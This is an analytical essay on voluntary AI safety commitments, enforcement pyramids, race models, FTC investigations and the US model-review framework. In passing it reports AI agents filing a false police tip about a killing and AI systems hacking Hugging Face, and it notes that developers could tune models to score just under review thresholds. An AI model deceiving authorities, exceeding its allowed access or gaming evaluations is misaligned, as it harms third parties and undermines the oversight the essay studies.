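The first shirker saves $3 million and loses only $0.5 million in reputation, while the other nine lose $4.5 million between them. Once four members shirk, the honest ones gain nothing from belonging. After a fifth shirks, they lose money by staying, so they leave or start shirking too. Eventually the name is worthless, and even the first shirker is worse off than if everyone had complied.

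Audits can prevent this if they catch shirkers often enough. If an audit catches a shirker half the time, and being caught costs $8 million in penalties and lost orders, the expected loss is $4 million and complying pays. If it catches only one in four, the expected loss falls to $2 million and shirking pays again. The audits must also cost each member no more than $2 million a year, or nobody has a reason to join.

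The $5 million is the weak point because, as Potoski and Prakash admit, outsiders may punish firms for staying out of a club without rewarding those that join, and each shopper may leave it to others to pay extra for greener goods. In an experiment they cite, learning that clothes makers belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution made women more likely to buy the clothes but had no effect on men or on customers of outlet stores. Organic food and efficient appliances sell better because buyers also expect better health or lower bills, an advantage that a club lacks if it protects people who never buy the product.

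Officials can instead reward firms for joining a voluntary programme by inspecting them less often, though this works only where there are laws to enforce. The Environmental Protection Agency promised no favours to firms in its 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, but a study that Potoski and Prakash cite found that inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent for participants and rose by 8 per cent for other firms.

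### Cato's defence of the White House accord

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defended the accord that the AI companies had signed. The accord asks each company for internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. Cato likes that companies can adapt these arrangements as their models change. It also approves of letting them choose auditors who don't hold a government licence, because it thinks licensing brings its own problems. Auditors may find a fault before it hurts anyone. If something does go wrong, the audits should help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident.

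Cato argues that because companies' promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish a company that broke them, so self-regulation wouldn't rely on goodwill alone.

Cato also sees gaps in the accord. A new AI company that never signed would have no obligations under it unless courts treated the accord as the industry's customary standard, which would take time. Smaller firms had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. The accord requires "robust" controls, but Cato asks who decides what is robust and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. Cato is most troubled by the lack of limits on the government. Because the accord doesn't list permitted sanctions, officials could punish companies with little justification, and Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning.

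The vagueness probably weakens Cato's own case for enforcement. The FTC could prove that a company had hired no auditor, but it would find it much harder to prove that the company's controls were not "robust", because no document defines the word. In green-club terms, a member that picks its own auditor also has some control over how likely it is to be caught.

### The reply to the charge of depoliticisation

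Defenders say a voluntary scheme took nothing away from voters if no law was coming. The Forest Stewardship Council began after governments had failed to agree on international forestry standards, and environmental groups helped to found it. Potoski and Prakash think this is hard to reconcile with the view that such schemes exist to prevent regulation. The council arguably politicised logging, in Hay's sense, by moving it from a private matter between timber firms and their customers into public debate.

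The reply depends on the claim that no law was coming, and companies can help make that claim true by lobbying against the law. Vandenbergh accepts that firms have reasons to use private schemes to displace stricter rules. Potoski and Prakash give the example of George W. Bush's administration, which set up voluntary climate programmes in place of binding ones. Shopping is also not a full substitute for voting, because rich customers have more say than poor ones and the people downstream of the dye works may not be customers at all.

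Defenders also argue that specialists, not Parliament, should settle technical details such as how to calibrate a sulphur meter. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, agree that legislatures have a "technical deficit" in turning legal aims into technical requirements for AI. But they also see a "democratic deficit" when industry supplies the standards, because many of the decisions depend on values. Expertise can therefore justify a company's choice of test for hacking ability, but not its decision about what score is acceptable.

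### Incentives and honest reporting

The information argument assumes that companies will report what they find even when doing so hurts them, or that somebody else can find out, because the managers who know best how to cut a paint shop's fumes also know best how to hide them. Defenders of self-regulation recognise this problem. *Business considerations for the trustworthy, responsible and ethical development of AI* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), describes self-regulation as a complement to law and says that companies must be open about their progress because their commitments are voluntary. Ball calls trust in the AI field "a risk worth taking", but wants clear transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies.

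The case also assumes that keeping the promise always costs a company less than breaking it. In the club of ten factories, the cost was a steady $3 million. For an AI developer, it may be close to nothing for months and then jump when a test result means holding back a finished model while rivals release theirs. A good reputation that is easily worth the cost of routine testing might not be worth the cost of that delay.

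Honest reporting can count against a company. In October 2026 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its AI agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House responded that such notification was "not optional". A company that had never looked for such an incident would have had nothing to disclose and would have kept its reputation. A club can reward the more careful company only if every member searches equally hard for faults and publishes what it finds, and if someone can check that it has done so.

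## The case for voluntary commitments backed by law

People who hold the third position on voluntary self-regulation would let companies write their own commitments, but want the law to back them. They expect a company to drop a promise that becomes expensive unless breaking it costs more than keeping it. A public inspectorate could check that every member of a self-regulating club looks equally hard for its own faults, and a court could punish a member that hid them.

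### From a polite request to a closure order

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, gave this position its best-known form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator talks to the company and tries to persuade it. If that fails, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and at the top it takes away the company's licence. It moves up only when the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the company reforms. Most cases should end near the base, where enforcement is cheap.

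Suppose an inspector asks a factory to fit a filter that costs $300,000, and ignoring the request carries an 80 per cent chance of a $200,000 fine. If that were the only penalty, ignoring the inspector would cost $160,000 on average, so the factory would do better to take the risk. But suppose a fined factory that still has no filter also faces an 80 per cent chance of a closure costing $2 million. A fined factory would then certainly buy the filter, so ignoring the first request means an 80 per cent chance of paying for both the fine and the filter, or $400,000 on average. A manager who foresees this will buy the filter at once because it is cheaper. The inspector's power to close the factory therefore leads the manager to comply with the first request, even though the inspector never uses that power.

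A regulator whose only power is to close a town's one hospital won't use it over a minor breach, and the hospital's managers know that. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want many sanctions of increasing severity, so that the regulator always has a credible next step.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that goes badly, it moves to what they call enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is illegal. Ordinary regulation comes above that. An AI developer's safety framework would fit the middle level if an agency had to approve it and could punish a breach. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators and companies would grow too close, so they wanted public-interest groups to have the regulator's information, a seat in the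 negotiations and the right to sue. This would let outsiders contest the rules, an opportunity that critics say voluntary schemes take away.

This approach requires a regulator that inspects often enough to know who is cooperating, and inspections of large American plants in the late 1990s were too rare for that. It also suits repeated small breaches better than a single disaster, because a warning issued after a disaster comes too late to prevent it.

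### A race between two AI developers

With a new technology, a regulator may also not know which conduct deserves punishment. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used evolutionary game theory to ask whether it would be better to punish only those who break a voluntary commitment.

In their model, two developers race for a large prize, such as control of a market. In each round, each developer acts either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs a little more, and unsafe work is *s* times as fast. The first to finish takes the prize, or they share it if they finish together. But an unsafe winner has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

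In most of the examples, *s* is 1.5, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round. The table shows what each developer earns per round, leaving out the small costs and sales along the way.

| Risk of disaster | Each earns if both are safe | Each earns if both are unsafe | An unsafe developer earns against a safe one | A safe developer earns against an unsafe one |
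|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because they reach the prize sooner. At 50 per cent, the developers face a dilemma because each does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but both then get 37.5 instead of the 50 they would get if both were safe. At 90 per cent, a developer with a safe rival no longer gains by being unsafe.

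Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever the risk, *p*, is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 per cent here. But developers don't tend to settle on safety by themselves until *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78 per cent. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe earns 25 on average by being safe, and it earns less than that by being unsafe only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers need some outside push to settle on safety.

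In the model, punishment slows a developer down. Punishing every unsafe act makes developers safer in the middle range of risk, but also in the low-risk range, where both developers would have gained by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator that knew the risk could avoid this by punishing unsafe acts only in the middle range. But people often learn how risky a new technology is only after it is widely used and hard to change.

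The proposed solution is to let the developers agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement holds only if both accept. A developer that refuses can then take risks without penalty, but one that accepts and cheats can be slowed, in the main examples from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a safe developer. This gives five strategies:

- Refuse the agreement and take risks openly.
- Refuse it but act safely anyway.
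- Accept it and cheat.
- Accept it and keep it, but leave cheats unpunished.
- Accept it, keep it and punish cheats, at some cost to one's own speed.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who copied whichever strategies earned most. At low risk, the open risk-takers took over. The punishers dominated in the lower part of the middle range, and players who acted safely without any agreement won at higher risks.

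In the middle range of risk, developers who refuse an agreement do worse than those who keep one, because the punishers act unsafely towards anyone who refuses. At a 50 per cent risk, a refuser earns 37.5, while two developers who keep an agreement earn 50 each. Cheating on an agreement would earn 75 if nobody punished it, so the sanction is needed. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

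### How real competition differs from the model

In the model, a disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own winnings, and Han and colleagues count only the two developers when they call an outcome collectively better. At a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe developers together earn 20 more per round than two safe ones. If their conduct also caused the public an expected loss of more than 20 per round, safety would be the better outcome, and punishing every unsafe act would no longer be over-regulation. The argument for leaving non-signers alone is therefore weakest for the risks that worry people most, such as an AI model helping someone make a pathogen, which could kill people outside the race.

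In the model, players can also see when a rival cheats and slow that rival down themselves. Real developers mostly can't see inside each other's laboratories and have few lawful ways to slow a rival. "Safe" has one clear meaning in the model, but real companies can argue over whether a test was good enough.

Most real pledges are also unilateral. In the model, a developer that keeps its promise while a rival races ahead earns nothing, as the last column of the table shows. Han and colleagues think the basic results would hold with more players, but they leave agreements among many developers to future work. If the same rule applied to six developers, one refusal could release the other five from their precautions. The model's players also learn by copying strategies that succeeded in many earlier races, whereas AI developers may get only one race. The model therefore supports punishing broken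 commitments, but it gives little reason to expect that companies will make strict ones.

### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The average in 1995 had been about 186 grams, so the target required a cut of about a quarter. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009.

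The agreement was stronger than an ordinary pledge. It set an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, and the Commission and the industry reported jointly on progress. From 2000, EU law also required member states to collect data on the new cars registered there. The Commission said it would propose legislation if the industry fell short.

ACEA's members met the interim target, partly by selling more diesel cars, but progress then slowed. In 2008 new cars of all makes averaged about 154 grams, so the industry had made roughly 32 of the 46 grams of cuts. The Commission concluded in February 2007 that the voluntary approach would miss its target. In April 2009 the EU adopted a binding regulation that set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with fines of up to €95 per car for each gram over the limit. New cars averaged less than 130 grams by 2013 and about 120 in 2015.

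The 1998 commitment applied to the association as a whole, so a maker of heavy cars could leave the cuts to a maker of small ones, and nobody could fine either company. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own target.

Average emissions fell by a little over 2 grams a year between 1995 and 2007, and by about 5 grams a year between 2007 and 2015. This is decent evidence that binding limits worked better, but fuel prices, the recession and national car taxes also pushed buyers towards smaller cars in the later period. Some of the improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real cars emitted about 9 per cent more than their official test figures in 2001 and about 40 per cent more in 2015.

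The Commission did carry out its threat, but slowly. The binding limit took full effect seven years after the original deadline, and it was only 10 grams stricter than the figure the carmakers had promised for 2008.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

Governments can sometimes use existing law to punish companies that break voluntary promises. In the United States, the FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, so a company that breaks a voluntary promise can face legal risk.

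Facebook told its users that they could keep their information private. In 2011 the FTC accused it of repeatedly letting others see that information, and Facebook settled by accepting an order on how it handled privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken the order. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with an order for the first breach and a fine for the second.

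This route has gaps for AI safety. A company that makes no promises hasn't deceived anyone, and one that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it may also escape liability. Companies therefore have a reason to make few or vague promises. A court might also decide that a promise about preventing pandemics doesn't affect which chatbot people choose. The ban on unfair practices partly fills these gaps because it doesn't depend on a promise. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data.

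The FTC is now investigating AI companies under these rules. The investigation became public on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the White House accord. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). According to a person with knowledge of the inquiry cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the FTC had taken early steps before July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face.

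On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Investigators would look in the marketing materials for claims that might have misled consumers. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of early November, it had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

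State governments can bring similar cases. Curi reports that on the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

### Soft law that leads to binding law

Governments make non-binding commitments too, and lawyers call such declarations, principles and guidelines "soft law". In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that some soft law is "iterative", meaning it prepares binding rules, and some is "substitutive", meaning it takes their place. Decades of iterative soft law, for example, preceded the EU's data protection law and shaped its content.

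Floridi looks for four features in a draft:

- a date for review or expiry
- a stated plan and timetable for a binding instrument
- specific duties for named actors
- some monitoring or reporting

A text with none of these features is almost certainly a substitute for legislation, and even one with all four may still fail if politicians lose interest. The carmakers' agreement does fairly well on this test because it had an interim target, a named industry, public monitoring and a warning that legislation would follow. The White House accord does worse. It names its signatories and requires audits, but the reports go to a committee of each company's board, and Baker Botts notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation.

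Floridi argues that substitutive texts do harm through a "crying wolf" effect. Unlike the false alarms in Aesop's fable, these warnings concern real dangers, but people learn that nobody acts on them. Governments issued declarations on AI at Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Each one that changes nothing makes the next easier to ignore. Companies keep taking part because signing requires little of them and refusing looks bad. Most of the public assumes that somebody is in charge, and campaigners use up their time on drafting panels. When campaigners ask for a law, officials can reply that governance is already under way.

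Floridi supports this with research on repeated disaster warnings and the history of internet companies' codes of conduct, but doesn't measure the effect for AI declarations. The two kinds are also easier to tell apart in hindsight. For example, midway through the decades before Europe's data protection law, a critic could reasonably have called the existing texts substitutive.

The essay is also inconsistent about AI developers' safety frameworks. Floridi first groups them with voluntary instruments that no outside body enforces, and later says that they have built-in consequences. Both descriptions are partly right. A framework may require a company to stop a release after a certain test result, but the company still has to apply that rule to itself.

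### A threat that can fade

Commitments that depend on a threat of law are only as strong as the threat, which politicians control. A company that expects a friendlier government next year has less reason to keep an expensive promise this year. It can also lobby to weaken the threat.

American politics in late 2026 shows how quickly the outlook can change, leaving companies to guess what both parties and a mostly vacant FTC will do. In the week before the accord, Trump wrote that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". When a Senate committee questioned an FTC nominee on 1 December, only two of the commission's five seats were filled (National Law Review, *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee*). Confirming the nominee would give the commission a third Republican. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating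 the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, gaining the power to issue subpoenas.

Climate policy has also moved in both directions. A University of Oxford team tracked rules in 37 jurisdictions. Trellis' opinion piece *Voluntary climate action isn't so voluntary anymore* reports that policymakers strengthened these rules 82 times in the latest policy cycle and weakened them 42 times. On balance, the threat of regulation grew.

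Officials can also use the threat for purposes unrelated to the promise. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's share-sale filing warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety. Anthropic has an interest in describing its regulators this way, but if officials punish companies for their opinions, other companies will learn to keep quiet about safety, whether or not they keep their promises.

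One remedy is to write the consequence into law beforehand. If the EU had passed a law in 1998 that automatically fined carmakers for missing the 140-gram target, nobody would have needed to win a new vote ten years later. A later parliament could repeal such a law, but it would have to do so openly. The matter would stay political, which people who worry about depoliticisation may see as an advantage.

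### Where the three positions part

The disagreement between the critics, the defenders and those who want legal backing comes down to four questions.

1. Does translating a conflict into procedures hide the choices in it? Critics say that it does, even when companies keep their word, and defenders reply that somebody has to settle the technical details. Legal backing doesn't resolve this, because a court can enforce a promise without asking whether it was the right promise.

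2. Does conduct change? Defenders think that reputation and customers can be enough, while supporters of legal backing expect little costly change without a threat. Because of selection effects, a fair test has to compare a scheme's members with similar companies that stayed out.

3. Is legislation delayed? Economic models of pre-emption suggest that companies may do just enough to keep a law away, yet several American states have passed AI laws despite the industry's promises. Defenders can also point to voluntary standards that legislators later copied.

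4. Can anyone independent check? Without such a check, a green club can't catch shirkers, and a regulator may never learn that a company has broken its promise. Critics, for their part, can't show what a company's chosen metric leaves out if only the company has the data.

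## How AI safety frameworks turn political choices into technical thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks tend to describe measurements of a model's abilities and decisions about acceptable risk in the same technical language, so readers can easily miss the shift from one to the other.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is useful to analyse because it is detailed and fairly candid. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Several steps lie between choosing a risk and releasing a model, and each involves one question that evidence could answer and another that it could not.

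| Step | Technical question | Value choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | What damage could the model do? | Which harms matter enough to include? |
| Write the threshold | Which abilities would make the harm likelier? | How much likelier is too much? |
| Run the test | How well does the model do on similar tasks? | How hard should the company look? |
| Interpret the result | What would this performance mean in a real attack? | Should doubt count for or against the model? |
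| Add safeguards | How many attacks do they stop? | How much should honest users put up with? |
| Decide on release | How much risk is left, and what are the benefits? | May some people gain while others bear the risk? |

### Choosing the risk and writing the threshold

Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. The policy sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on social effects. A model would not cross a threshold by putting thousands of clerks out of work, though some people would worry more about that than about a remote chance of sabotage.

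According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Under this definition, 600 accidents with one death each would not qualify. The figures closely follow the definition in California's SB 53, so in this case a legislature had already chosen the threshold in public.

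Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause that damage, but it gives no number for "significantly".

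The threshold for automated AI research is more exact. One way for a model to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace, because two years' growth would fit into one. This is easier to check than "significantly", but someone at Anthropic still had to choose the number, because no measurement shows that doubling the pace is dangerous and that speeding it up by 80 per cent is not.

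### Testing the model and reading the result

Engineers do most of the work at this stage, but they still have to use judgement. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy updates page that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models' abilities. A developer can always spend another month trying to draw out a dangerous ability, so it has to decide when it has looked hard enough.

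In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It took the more cautious course and still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Another company might have used the same results to justify doing nothing, and critics could not have proved it wrong from statistics alone.

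### Safeguards and the decision to release

Anthropic's safeguards against weapons include programs that screen questions and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. A stricter filter stops more attackers but also refuses more questions from biology students. Engineers can estimate both effects at every setting, but they can't calculate how many students' questions it is right to refuse in order to stop one attacker.

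Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The report must explain whether, and why, Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. Nobody outside the company has a vote, including people who would bear the risk without using the model.

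Company leaders have similar power elsewhere. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. (OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).) Google DeepMind (2025) is unusually direct in saying that its own process includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

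On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from such a model. OpenAI believed that its safeguards did so, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*, and planned to limit access to the hacking abilities. It released Astra soon afterwards. Crossing the highest threshold changed the conditions for release, and OpenAI itself decided that it had met them.

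### A rise from 1 per cent to 2 per cent

A small group trying to build a biological weapon might have a 1 per cent chance of success without a certain model and a 2 per cent chance with it. In principle, researchers could detect this difference by setting volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, letting half of them use the model, and comparing the two halves' success rates. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they would need about 2,300 volunteers in each half. That is a very large trial, so they would probably have to infer the difference from smaller and easier tests.

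Even a perfect measurement of how much a model increases the danger would not settle whether the increase is acceptable. If a model raised the share of attempts that succeed from 1% to 2%, one person could truthfully say that it doubles the danger, and another that 98 attempts in 100 still fail. Either could claim that Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" supports their view.

The number of deaths depends on how many groups attempt an attack, which can't be learned from testing the model. If the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and each success kills 10,000 people, then 50 groups making one attempt each over a decade would raise the expected toll from 5,000 to 10,000. With only two groups, it would rise from 200 to 400. The number of groups is still a factual question, and intelligence agencies may be able to narrow the range.

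If the same model also sped up medical research enough to save 8,000 lives over the decade, releasing it would save a net 3,000 lives, even with 50 groups trying. People who agreed on all these numbers could still disagree about what to do. Someone who simply adds up lives would release the model. Someone else might answer that a company has no right to expose people to a weapon without their consent, even if others gain more than they lose. A third person might want to wait a year for better filters and accept that some patients will die in the meantime.

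The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. If five developers each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to the attackers' chance of success, each can truthfully say that it added little to an existing danger, even though together they have doubled it. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic guards against this by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. But it may still argue that a release is justified partly because rivals' models pose the same risk. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the risk report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to hold it to its public mission.

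### What outsiders gain from a written threshold

A developer with no framework still makes all these choices, perhaps without recording them. Defenders of frameworks can fairly say that publishing these choices lets outsiders find problems in them. For example, after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress could be read as doubling researchers' productivity, which need not speed up progress by as much. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress itself.

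Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Critics can quote that promise if a report seems evasive.

This is a good reply to the charge that thresholds hide choices, but a weaker one to the charge that companies make those choices alone. The readers obtained a clearer definition in April, but Anthropic could have refused if they had asked for a stricter one.

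A written threshold opens a company's decision to argument only to the extent that people can act on what they read. They need the company's reasons, because a bare number is hard to dispute. Those who would bear the risk need some part in choosing the level, and another body needs the power to overrule the company if it rejects a good objection.

Anthropic does best at publishing its reasons, though it may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, and it discloses where it has done so. It is weaker on participation. It usually asks trusted outsiders for comments, and it must obtain a full outside review if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. These reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release. An outside body also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes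 were good.

The board and the Trust have some power to refuse, but both are part of the company's structure. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Anthropic thereby concedes much of what the critics say about who should make the final decision.

### Whether to build the system at all

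Frameworks mostly set the conditions under which a company can go ahead with a system, and deal much less with whether anyone should build it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version does not include a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but if every company reasons this way, none can decide that the system should not be built.

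OpenAI's leaders have said that this decision belongs to society. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations.

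OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the scores that OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The main difficulty, which a better metric would not remove, is that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. People might use perplexity to judge how close a model is to a limit, but they would still have to decide which institution should choose the limit.

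### The American review of new models

In 2026 the US government began to make some of these choices itself, though largely in secret. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

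The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The 30-day limit came from bargaining. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. More time would help officials find dangers but would cost companies sales and delay useful products, and no experiment can show how to weigh these against each other. Because the order is public, people can at least see what limit the government chose.

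*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents. Three days later, they went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document.

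Most of what the public knows about the text comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about such meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, some of them said that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers don't release the underlying files) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September added that the final text had no process for reporting incidents to the public. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

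The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. This is a major choice because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people already have. Officials may have had good reasons, such as helping American open models compete with Chinese ones, but outsiders can't assess those reasons because nobody has published them.

Companies may also feel less free to refuse a review than the word "voluntary" suggests. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by the policy consultant De Mooy (2026). The order creates no licences, but a developer that turned down a review would know that the government has other ways to stop a release.

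### Reasons for keeping the text secret

The White House did not intend to publish its AI framework, Forlini (2026) reported in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. It declined to comment, and Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice or something else. The order classifies the tests of hacking ability, but it neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework. In June the administration did cite national security as its reason for telling the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests advanced models, to stop publishing its reports on them, according to Mahasenan (2026) in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*.

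There is a serious case for some secrecy. If the tests were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the level that triggers a review. A foreign intelligence service could identify attacks that American officials had not thought to test for. A report that a model can break into certain power-station software might reach attackers before anyone had fixed the software. Companies would also hesitate to hand over unreleased models if the review might expose their trade secrets.

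These reasons apply mainly to the tests, the results and the details of storage, and do little to justify hiding how long a review can last, what happens when the time runs out, or how a company can appeal. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, and points out that American export controls have combined openness with secrecy for decades. Officials published limits on encryption key length and similar properties so that companies knew their obligations, but kept their assessment methods classified.

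A similar arrangement for AI could screen models against a public threshold and examine them with secret tests. American proposals have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, and the EU uses 10²⁵. De Mooy concedes that such thresholds are crude, because a developer can greatly improve a model after its main training with little extra computation. But a company could at least predict whether to expect a review. De Mooy also wants officials to give written reasons, allow appeals to another authority and publish yearly statistics on the models they have reviewed.

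### The September letter

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking for the framework's release, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. The lead signatories were the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which published the letter. The others ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen.

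The coalition argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could give them an advantage over smaller and open-source developers. It also wanted members of Congress to have full access to the framework while drafting AI laws. The second argument seems stronger, since legislators can hardly decide whether to copy, change or abolish a process whose rules they can't read.

Publication would not give outsiders a say in setting the threshold, and the letter did not ask for a body that could overturn the NSA director's decisions. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wanted to move oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

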